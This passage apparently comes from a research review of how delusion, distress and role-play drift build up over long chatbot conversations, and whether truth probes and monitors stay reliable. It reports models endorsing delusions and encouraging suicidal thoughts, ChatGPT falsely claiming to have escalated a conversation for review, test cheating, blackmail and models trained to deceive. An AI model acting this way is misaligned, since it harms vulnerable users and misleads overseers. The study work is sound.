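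Emotional content could build up over a conversation as a lasting state in the model, or only as earlier text that the model retrieves when it is relevant. Suppose a user talks about a bereavement for ten turns, asks for help with a spreadsheet at turn 11, and mentions the funeral at turn 12. With a lasting state, the "sad" reading would still be raised at turn 11 and would fade over the following turns. With retrieval, the reading should be near its usual level at turn 11 and jump back up at turn 12, perhaps higher than at turn 1 because the model now has ten turns of grief to draw on. In that case, a monitor checking turn 11 would find nothing unusual, even though the earlier conversation could still affect the reply at turn 12.

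The study did not take repeated readings over long emotional conversations, which would test this prediction. Its closest measurements come from individual transcripts of other tasks. In one coding task, the "desperate" reading was low at first, rose as the model's attempts kept failing, and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. In a blackmail transcript, the reading fell when the model answered an email praising its work. The rise looks like accumulation, but the model's situation also got worse with each failure. The quick falls fit better with a signal that follows the current situation than with one that accumulates.

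Length can also matter because the model detects it. In a long programming session, the "desperate" reading rose when the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

### Case studies of distressed and deluded users

Lu and colleagues followed emotional conversations turn by turn, but measured projections on the Assistant Axis rather than emotion vectors. In their case studies, a person or another model played a vulnerable user. The team then replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a set level.

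| Conversation | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| A user comes to believe that they are uncovering a theory of AI sentience (Qwen 3 32B) | Qwen hedges at first, then affirms the theory and dismisses the family's worries | Qwen discusses AI consciousness with caution and steers the user towards healthier behaviour |
| A user confides a traumatic experience and withdraws from other people (Qwen 3 32B) | Qwen promises to be a constant companion, supports the withdrawal and misses a possible sign of suicide risk | Qwen offers support and gently suggests contact with others |
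| A user grows attached to the model (Llama 3.3 70B) | Llama is cautious at first, then claims a special bond and later encourages suicidal thoughts | Llama recognises serious distress and suggests contact with others |

The projection fell during all three uncapped conversations. In the first, the user kept rejecting Qwen's hedged answers and insisted that something more than pattern matching was going on. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were concerned, Qwen was far from the Assistant, and it replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". Its projection stayed low for the rest of the conversation. The users' messages also became more extreme, so the fall could simply be a response to each new message.

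Capping made the replies safer, but the comparison doesn't make clear how. The team capped every turn, so by the end the capped model's history contained its own more careful replies. The better final answers could come from the cap on the current reply, from the safer history, or from both. A cleaner test would cap only the last turn. Beckmann and Butlin found that editing the stored results for earlier replies changed the persona of later ones, which suggests that the history matters.

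Lu and colleagues found that the capped conversations still flowed reasonably well, even though the users' messages stayed the same. The three examples don't show how often such failures happen. The case studies also aren't an independent test of the capping settings, because the team used them to confirm its choice of those settings. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to respond to a person at risk.

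Sofroniew and colleagues tested a similar situation in a single message. The user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the model really listened, and asked it not to object. Sonnet 4.5 immediately said it was concerned. This is a much better response than the uncapped Qwen gave its isolated user, but Sonnet 4.5 is a different and more capable model, so comparing them can't show the effect of a dozen earlier turns. Measuring that effect would require giving one model the same message at turn 1 and at turn 15.

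### Separating delusion from distress

In all three of Lu and colleagues' examples, some combination of distress, false beliefs and attachment grew. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) separated distress from delusion in 4,200 simulated 16-turn conversations. They studied only the text of the replies, so their results don't show what happens in the models' activations.

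The researchers used 40 published cases to create 30 fictional users, each with one of three kinds of delusion: that an AI is sentient or godlike, that an AI is a uniquely important companion, or that the user has a spiritual mission. Another model played each user in two versions, only one of which included the delusion. Both versions began with the same untroubled turns and followed the same schedule of increasing distress, ending with four turns in which the user was at risk of harming themselves or others. A separate model scored each reply, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

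The six models tested differed widely in how often they confirmed a user's delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. In the version without the delusion, every model's rate was below 6%.

The delusion also changed how often models directed users to professional or other support. For OLMo-3-7B, the share of conversations with at least one such suggestion in the last four turns fell from 66% with distress alone to 22% with a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, it fell from 37% to 11%. Counted by reply, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested support more often when the user was deluded. Llama did so even though it often endorsed the delusion, so one safety score isn't enough to capture both behaviors.

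Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cautious as the conversations with deluded users progressed. When each stage of distress lasted four turns, it suggested support in 67% of conversations at the first sign of mild distress and in nearly all of them by turn 8. A long, emotional conversation therefore doesn't always make a model less safe.

The models may have failed because the delusion hid the user's distress from them. To check this, Aquilina and colleagues had models rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, the models rated it as moderate in 93.6 to 100% of cases without a delusion and 88.1 to 99.4% of cases with one. The team concludes that the models recognise distress but fail to act on it. However, the ratings only show that models can identify distress when asked. A probe or an emotion vector could help test whether they also use this information when nobody asks.

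The study also provides evidence on whether the effect of a user's distress on the model accumulates. It used three schedules, all 16 turns long, in which the user spent two, four or eight turns in moderate distress before the final stage. If each turn of moderate distress made the model less cautious, the longest spell should have produced the worst results, but the schedule had a negligible effect on average safety. The experiment can't rule out an effect of the total number of turns, because every conversation had the same length.

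In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer suggestions of support (r = −0.44). In conversations with distress alone, they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26). Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer suggestions in both kinds of conversation. Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to object later. This is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. A model that readily accepts false premises will tend to produce long runs and few suggestions of support, even if its earlier replies have no effect on its later ones.

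Adding a step before each reply gave some evidence about what could stop this pattern. Having the model rate the user's distress reduced harmful replies mainly in conversations without delusions. Having it check for delusional beliefs and then write advice on how to respond made it less likely to confirm a delusion, though OLMo's check missed 80% of delusional messages. Models that first summarised the conversation confirmed delusions somewhat more often, perhaps because the summary restated the delusion just before the reply. The simulated users responded to what the models wrote, so each step could also change the rest of the conversation, and these comparisons do not isolate its direct effect on replies.

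### Delusions in real chat histories

Sixteen turns is short compared with the conversations in reported cases. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most had donated their chats through a support group. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o, one had used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. A language model, which made some errors, labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

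The team then estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages predicted later ones. For a chatbot reply at turn t, their model has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁z₁(t) + β₂z₂(t)

where p is the probability that the reply endorses a delusion. The quantity z₁ sums the remaining influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ does the same for the chatbot's own. Each new delusional message increases the relevant sum, and its contribution then shrinks by a fixed proportion per turn. The left side is called the log-odds, and an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. A matching equation describes the user's messages.

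| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect, but little of it remains after a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies starts much weaker but lasts longer, with about a quarter left after five turns. If every reply endorsed the delusion, this influence would accumulate until it levelled off at around four times that of a single reply.

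The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies was the strongest pathway on average. Its mean contribution of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional reply, which for a typical participant would raise the chance from about 7% to 19%. The pathway's influence also tended to stay high or low for long stretches. Its correlation was detectable up to 17 chatbot messages apart, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

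The chatbots also seem to have influenced the users. A version of the model without that influence fitted the data much worse, which suggests the chatbots weren't merely echoing beliefs their users would have expressed anyway. But both tests measure prediction, which Mehta and colleagues caution doesn't establish cause. A shared topic could produce much of the same pattern. If a user and a chatbot discuss the chatbot's supposed awakening for 40 messages, delusional replies will cluster even if none makes the next more likely. The labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, so the analysis can't compare replies on the same topic.

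The results fit what Sofroniew and colleagues found about looking back at earlier text. A chatbot that draws on its own earlier replies could keep a delusion going without any lasting internal state. However, Mehta and colleagues had only transcripts, and they note that their labels describe the chatbot's output, not its internal state.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of Allan Brooks's 2025 conversations with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

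When Brooks realised this was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT went along with his new view of events and said it was escalating the conversation for review. When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT insisted it was true, and a few hours later it claimed to have submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to do this.

The exchange contains both patterns these studies describe. ChatGPT followed Brooks's latest message when it accepted that something had gone wrong, then stuck to its own earlier claim when he asked about the report. The transcript can't show whether ChatGPT represented the claim as false while making it. It also doesn't show that the preceding weeks caused the false claim, because a chatbot might make the same claim to a user who asked it to report a problem in their first message.

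## Factuality and ethics directions that reverse within a conversation

Transcripts like Brooks's don't show whether a model represents its own false claims as false. A factuality probe could help answer that if it still measures factuality late in a conversation. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, suggest that a probe may not still measure factuality for the topic under discussion.

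### Scoring both answers to a question

The team used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions should have the same answer whatever came before them. They cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions concern the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). A language model drafted each question and then rewrote it so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Because "Yes" is right as often as "No", a probe can't score well just by telling the two words apart.

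For every question, the researchers gave Gemma both answers in turn, as if it had just written them, and recorded the activation at the answer word, so they had a reading for the answer Gemma would reject as well as the one it would choose. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the other 10% for testing. They repeated the readings at later turns with the same probe. Turn 0 is an empty context.

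The team picked the layer where the probe did best on the held-out generic questions, including when those questions followed the conversation under study. This favours a probe that stays accurate on generic questions, so some of the stability on them comes from how the layer was picked. It doesn't favour a reversal on the topic questions, which the team didn't use to pick the layer.

### The margin score

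To summarise a whole set of questions, the team used a margin score:

M = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and φ = w · h + b is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. The offset b cancels in the subtraction. M is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual ones do.

Suppose a set has only two questions, with these invented scores:

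| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you experience qualia?", turn 0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| "Are you without qualia?", turn 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| "Do you experience qualia?", turn 10 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| "Are you without qualia?", turn 10 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The margin falls from +5.5 to −2.0, but a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed. The second question's factual answer still scores higher than its non-factual one. The margin counts only the gap between the two scores, so this question still adds 1.0 to the total at turn 10, even though the probe would classify both of its answers as non-factual. Because the margin is a sum, it also grows with the number of questions, so its sign is easier to compare between question sets than its size.

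### Opposite day

In the first test, a three-turn prompt begins with a user announcing that it is opposite day and asking for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply agrees, and two sample questions follow with absurd answers, such as that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The researchers then asked the held-out science questions. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank a lot after the announcement and reversed over the two examples. Gemma's own answers to general questions fell from 99.0% correct to 11.8%.

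The team also trained a probe on yes/no questions about ethics, and its margin turned negative over the same three turns. It is more likely that the probes had learned to detect the answer the situation calls for, a possibility the researchers raise, than that a game had changed Gemma's values. Assistant training rewards factual and ethical answers, so in ordinary prompts the answer the situation calls for is also the factual or ethical one, and a probe trained only on those prompts can't distinguish the two.

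To separate them, the team trained a second factuality probe on every generic training question twice, once in an empty context and once after the opposite-day prompt, labeling the answers by the facts both times. For example, the factual answer to whether the Earth is larger than the sun is "No" in both versions, but the opposite-day prompt calls for "Yes". A probe that detected the expected answer would therefore get the opposite-day half of its training data wrong. The team used this more robust probe for its main factuality results from then on.

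The paper doesn't report a more robust probe for ethics or follow the ethics direction through longer conversations, so the evidence that an ethics signal can reverse comes from the simpler kind of probe and one game. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals in factuality and ethics, though less cleanly, and it had answered only about 73 to 86% of these questions correctly in an empty context. This is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that what a model represents as ethical may flip during a conversation, and it is little indication of whether a model's values drift in ordinary use.

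### Two replayed conversations

The more robust probe was given a harder test on two conversations that contained no instruction to answer falsely. The first was part of a real exchange about machine consciousness. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes the original, in which Shanahan talked with Claude 3 Opus for 49 turns and about 43,000 words in March 2024. It opened with Shanahan cueing Claude to play a part. He "whispered" that nobody would see the reply if Claude whispered too, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote one about an AI called Charlie that longs to speak more freely.

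In the second conversation, which a language model wrote for the experiment, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations to Gemma, changing names where necessary so that Gemma appeared to be the speaker.

By the end of each conversation, the margin for topic questions was negative, while the margin for generic questions was roughly unchanged. Gemma's answers also changed. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly, which measures behaviour and is not a probe score.

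| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

On chakras, Gemma went from mostly right to wrong on every question. On consciousness, it still gave the answer labelled factual more than a third of the time, which is closer to guessing (50%) than to a full reversal (0%). After a conversation in which it had called itself a god, Gemma got only 63.3% of questions about identity right, although it still did well on science questions. It was therefore reliable on "generic" facts only as long as the conversation didn't touch on them.

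Another weakness of the consciousness questions is that people disagree about the right answers. Labelling "No" as the factual answer to whether Gemma experiences qualia is a reasonable convention, but a reversal on that question is only a change from the model's starting point. The team included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

These results would be a serious problem for a monitor that stopped a conversation whenever a model represented its own statement as non-factual. After the chakras conversation, such a monitor would tend to let false claims about chakras through and flag the corrections. Regular checks on basic science questions wouldn't reveal the fault, because the monitor's probe would still pass them.

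The reversal doesn't seem to come from an unlucky choice of layer or probe. Layers can matter a great deal, even without a conversation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, though the problem was gone by the middle layers. In Gemma, however, factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and from there on, topic questions scored below generic ones at every layer. The simpler probe, trained without opposite day, also gave much the same results as the sturdier one in both conversations, so training on opposite day did little to protect against the reversal.

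The team also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for one that gives "Yes" and "No" opposite values. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After the conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on the topic questions, and often worse than chance on the generic ones too. How stable generic facts appear therefore depends partly on the probe, and a less reliable method would have suggested that they had shifted along with the topic facts.

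### Changing the speaker, the framing and the model

Gemma did not write any of this text, but the signal reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, as the first section described.

A more revealing control was a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming that they were conscious and the other that they were not. After a few turns, the factuality signal for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. This is hard to reconcile with a signal that builds up steadily over the context. After several rounds the context holds arguments for both sides, so such a signal should have changed less with each new speech.

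However, whenever Gemma had just played the believer, the most recent text also argued for consciousness, so the swings could depend on the role or on the last few hundred words, whoever wrote them. Attributing the same speech to the user in one version and to the model in another would separate the two explanations.

The signal could also partly reverse after moving in one direction for a long time. The team added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems. In the scripted reply, the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially, undoing much of the earlier change, but stayed below zero. The remaining change might be an effect of the earlier text that the critic's role doesn't cancel, or the model might not have fully taken on the new role.

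The same exchange also lowered the probe's margin for generic questions, which the team didn't expect, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that playing a self-critic might make the model less confident about its next answers. Whatever the reason, the margin can fall while the model's accuracy stays high, even on basic science.

Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. In two further scripts, the user asks for a science fiction story and the model supplies one. The readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious and shares Gemma's name. Both stories appear in the model's own turn, so writing strange claims isn't enough to reverse the signal. It seems to matter whether the model makes the claims as itself or as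 the author of obvious fiction. But the stories also take only one request and one reply, while the conversations have many exchanges, and a story may bear less directly on the questions that follow.

Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4B version showed little reliable change on topic questions. Larger models may adapt more to their context, which would make this problem worse as models grow. The researchers add that the 4B model may instead be poor at processing long contexts, and three sizes of one model family are too few to tell which explanation is right.

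### Role or belief

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversals as role-play rather than as a deeper change in the model's knowledge or "beliefs". The idea goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), and Murray Shanahan co-wrote both papers. On this account, a chatbot's instructions sketch a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. Each exchange then adds to the sketch or overrides part of it, so a user can lead the model into a role that its developers never intended.

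Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model just gives answers that fit its previous ones, without picking an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They argue that a model similarly never commits to one character. Many characters are compatible with the text so far, and the conversation narrows them down.

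The swings during the argument fit this account, since a system that weighed the evidence for both sides would be expected to settle on a position. The researchers also cite the similarity between replayed and live conversations, but this is weaker support, because a conversation that could persuade a model should do so regardless of who wrote the model's lines.

A conversation full of claims about chakras might also shift the truth readings for chakra questions directly, without the model adopting a character. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested how sentences in the context affect truth readings for a later sentence. Moving a premise along the probe's direction also partly moved related sentences along it. Context irrelevant to a sentence's truth had a sizeable effect too, so some movement should be expected after almost any text. Stories also contain many claims but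 have only a weak effect, which counts against this being the whole explanation, although a model could plausibly discount a premise that it represents as fiction.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) suggests that playing a role is not enough to reverse the signal. The study tested 15 historical characters on Llama 3.3 70B. It compared falsehoods that a character would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that a luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A system prompt made the model identify as the character every time, but the falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored only slightly higher than the others and stayed on the false side.

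Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, where nobody is speaking in character. This probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the results changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored the statements in the model's own turn.

Evidence from Gemma 3 27B itself also supports this. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe partly on questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, which is similar to the opposite-day training. In their test with characters who deny plain facts, the probe still ranked true answers above false ones when both appeared under the character's instructions, with an average AUROC of 0.900 over 15 characters. For the two characters most like the chakras conversation, an astrologer and a life coach who teaches "quantum manifestation", it scored 0.999 and 0.843. Its lowest score was 0.693,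 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world, which is poor but does not indicate a reversal.

So a role doesn't reverse every truth probe, even in the model where Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals. There are several possible explanations. A long conversation may establish a character more firmly than one line of instructions does. Claims about the model's own nature may be easier to shift than claims about the moon landing. The difference may also come from the probes, which read different tokens and were trained on different questions. An obvious next step would be to run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation, and they suggest testing probes on drift over longer conversations.

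The contrast between role and belief is also less clear than it seems. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as "role-play all the way down", with the helpful Assistant as one more character. On that view, the reading at turn 0 already belongs to a role, and the experiment compares one character's answers with another's. No measurement could then show that the model's beliefs had changed, because the model would have no beliefs apart from those of its characters. To test whether a model holds a belief or is only playing a part, researchers have to say how its behavior would differ between the two cases.

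Sturgeon and colleagues propose two such tests. In the first, they present a false claim as the model's own statement, challenge it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and record whether the model stands by the claim. In the second, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model reasons from it. Llama 3.3 70B models fine-tuned to play historical characters defended the characters' false beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. For comparison, the team trained a model to show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. This model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and its truth readings also moved further.

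Both figures come from changes to the weights, so they don't predict the effect of a conversation, but the same tests would work on Gemma after the chakras conversation. Role-play would be the natural description if Gemma dropped its claims when first challenged, but it would explain very little if Gemma defended them and used them in unrelated tasks. In the closest experiment, the added evaluation exchange, Lampinen and colleagues wrote the model's retraction themselves, so the result can't show which Gemma would do.

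### Steering at different points in a conversation

If a direction's meaning changes during a conversation, the effect of steering along it may change too. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues needed a different direction from the one behind the margin score, because steering at the answer word would be too late to change the answer. They fitted a new probe to the token just before the answer to predict whether Gemma would say "Yes" or "No", again using generic questions with and without opposite day.

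In an empty context, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to everything, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, steering had about the same effect as in an empty context. A developer who tested the intervention only on short prompts and the consciousness conversation could have wrongly concluded that it was reliable.

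Steering can also move a model the wrong way without a long conversation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studied directions that average the differences between many pairs of contrasting examples. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. An average of dissimilar differences represented individual pairs poorly. A reversal after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the conversation caused it, unless steering works normally on the same questions without the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues made this comparison.

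Steering may also stop working over many turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3 8B towards five concepts through 20-turn conversations with fixed follow-up messages, and measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept. For one common method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, that share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt asking for the concept instead, the share fell from 91% to 71%. Each garbled reply becomes part of the context for the next, so the decline under steering looks more like accumulating damage to the text than a change in the direction's meaning.

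Neither problem rules out activation capping, but Lu and colleagues capped every turn in their case studies, so the model never drifted far before the intervention began. The case studies therefore didn't test whether a direction computed from single replies would still work on a model that had already drifted, and the chakras result is a reason to test this.

Lampinen and colleagues say explicitly that their steering experiment doesn't show that the reversed factuality signal affects what Gemma says. They measured the margin at the answer word, when the answer was already in place, but steered along another direction at an earlier token, where activations play a different part in the computation. They also haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversals, and they tested only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

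Lampinen and colleagues also caution that asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. Poulis and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. In their experiments on four models with up to about 9 billion parameters, telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction and how well probes carried over to other tasks. Every reading in Lampinen and colleagues' study follows a direct factual question. A user deep in a conversation about chakras may never ask one, and the readings can't show how the model represents its claims when no one has asked.

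## What a reversed probe does and does not show

Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality probe can start to rank false answers above true ones. In September 2026, Jayabahu showed that a low score is not enough to conclude that the model has stopped representing the facts or is hiding them. If the true answer and the expected answer are the same in every example used to fit a probe, we can't tell from those examples which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and it is the same problem that opposite day exposed.

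### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu studied the problem with a game in which the two answers can differ. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it while claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It replies in a two-letter code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter. In this pair of trials, only the word "ally" or "rival" differs:

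| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer (L means 0, K means 1) | K | L |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ally trials only. Labelling these trials by the secret bit or by the expected answer gives the same labels, so the researcher gets the same probe either way. Whether the probe tracks the secret bit or the expected answer should affect its output only on rival trials. It should classify the rival trial above as a 1 if it tracks the secret bit and as a 0 if it tracks the expected answer.

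The probe's scores under these two interpretations always sum to one on rival trials. The expected answer to a rival is always the opposite of the secret bit, so changing from one labelling to the other turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Each pair of trials that the probe ranked correctly then counts as ranked wrongly, and the reverse:

AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(secret bit)

For example, suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials whose secret bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two whose bit is 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four comparisons, 0.6 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for the secret bit and 0.75 for the expected answer. The two values would sum to 1 for any probe on any model, because the expected answer in these trials is the opposite of the secret bit.

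### Fitting on both kinds of trial

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which Jayabahu trained with rewards until it gave rivals the false answer on every trial tested. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials was almost perfectly reversed on rival trials, with an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit over three training runs. By the equation above, its AUROC for the expected answer was 0.994. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the true answer could still be read from them.

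The better probe also had advantages unrelated to aliasing. It used about 700 examples while the other used about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. It also needed rival trials with the truth already labelled, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying.

Perfect aliasing doesn't guarantee a reversal. Jayabahu trained two models from the same Llama 3.1 8B with different training settings. One lied to rivals on every trial, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.056. The other gave rivals the same value whatever the secret was, and its probe scored 0.815. The result also depends on the layer. In the models with reversed probes whose layers Jayabahu plotted, an ally-fitted probe recovered the secret bit perfectly at earlier layers. This would make sense if activations near the output increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

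### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can create an apparent reversal by fitting a new probe for each condition. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B, without reward training, 14 differently worded system prompts telling it to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's truth signal. A single probe, fitted under one reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same prompts.

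The earlier scores of 0.080 (refitted) and 0.986 (frozen) came from the prompt with the largest gap. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that prompt, so the usual accuracy check could not have distinguished them. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted probe's low score, because under another prompt the model lied to rivals almost equally often (80.3% of the time, compared with 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

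Frozen probes can also mislead. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities. Probes fitted on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests whether a direction keeps its meaning, so it can fail even when the information is readable along another direction, which a refitted probe can detect.

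Lampinen and colleagues froze their factuality probe, so refitting can't explain the reversals they found. But the 0.282 result shows that a frozen probe can fall below chance even when the right answer can still be read along a different direction.

### The secret is in the prompt

The most important limitation of the main experiment is that the prompt contains the secret. A probe that recovers it perfectly may be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt, which would be much weaker evidence about what the model believes. The harder version partly addresses this. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, and three attempts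 to train one to do so with rewards failed.

Reading the secret with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu steered the fully deceptive Gemma along the direction that read the truth perfectly, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model that had only been told to deceive, steering along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% on trials where the secret bit was 1. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial read the truth better, but steering along it moved that share only between 37% and 52%.

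### From the game to a conversation

The game suggests that a probe can reverse while the truth remains perfectly readable from the model's activations, but this may not hold in the conversation about chakras. To deceive a rival, or to play opposite day, a model has to use the true answer to work out its opposite, so the truth must be available somewhere in its computation. In the chakras conversation, the false claims are already in the text, and the model can repeat them without using anything it learned about chakras in training. A reversed score alone therefore doesn't show whether the activations still carry the factual answer.

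The chakra questions can't show whether the probe was tracking the factual labels in reverse or tracking Gemma's answers. Gemma got every one of them wrong after the conversation, so its answers were the opposite of the factual labels, and the probe's AUROCs against the two must sum to one. The consciousness questions are more useful because Gemma still gave the factual answer to 36.4% of them. If the probe favours the factual answer on those questions and the non-factual one on the rest, it is tracking Gemma's answers, but if it favours the non-factual answer throughout, it is tracking something else, such as the position that Gemma's character has been defending.

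Training on opposite day also left one kind of aliasing in place. A person playing opposite day still believes the facts and only says the reverse. For a question whose factual answer is "Yes", the possible labels are:

| Context | Factual answer | Expected answer | Answer the speaker seems to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chakras conversation | Yes | No | No |

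Lampinen and colleagues fitted their more robust probe on contexts like those in the first two rows. Those contexts separate the facts from the expected answer, but not from what the speaker seems to believe. Separating the facts from the speaker's apparent beliefs requires training examples from characters who sincerely hold false beliefs, labeled according to the facts. The examples should also include characters who are right about the same topics, because otherwise the probe could learn to reverse whatever the character claims.

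### Lie detectors and characters with false beliefs

von Klinski and colleagues came closest to testing what such a probe would find, with their 15 characters who deny plain facts. These included a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, with about 100 questions each. The team tested nine existing probes and a new one of their own on three models.

Most of the existing probes did well when the Assistant's true answers and the characters' false ones each followed the system prompt that had produced them. Several did much worse when both followed the character's prompt, which then couldn't give the false answer away. A further test sets truth against obedience. The system prompt might demand an answer in square brackets, and the probe then has to rank the correct "(13)" above the incorrect "[11]" as an answer to 7 + 6. These are the AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama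 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with a forced wrong answer (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

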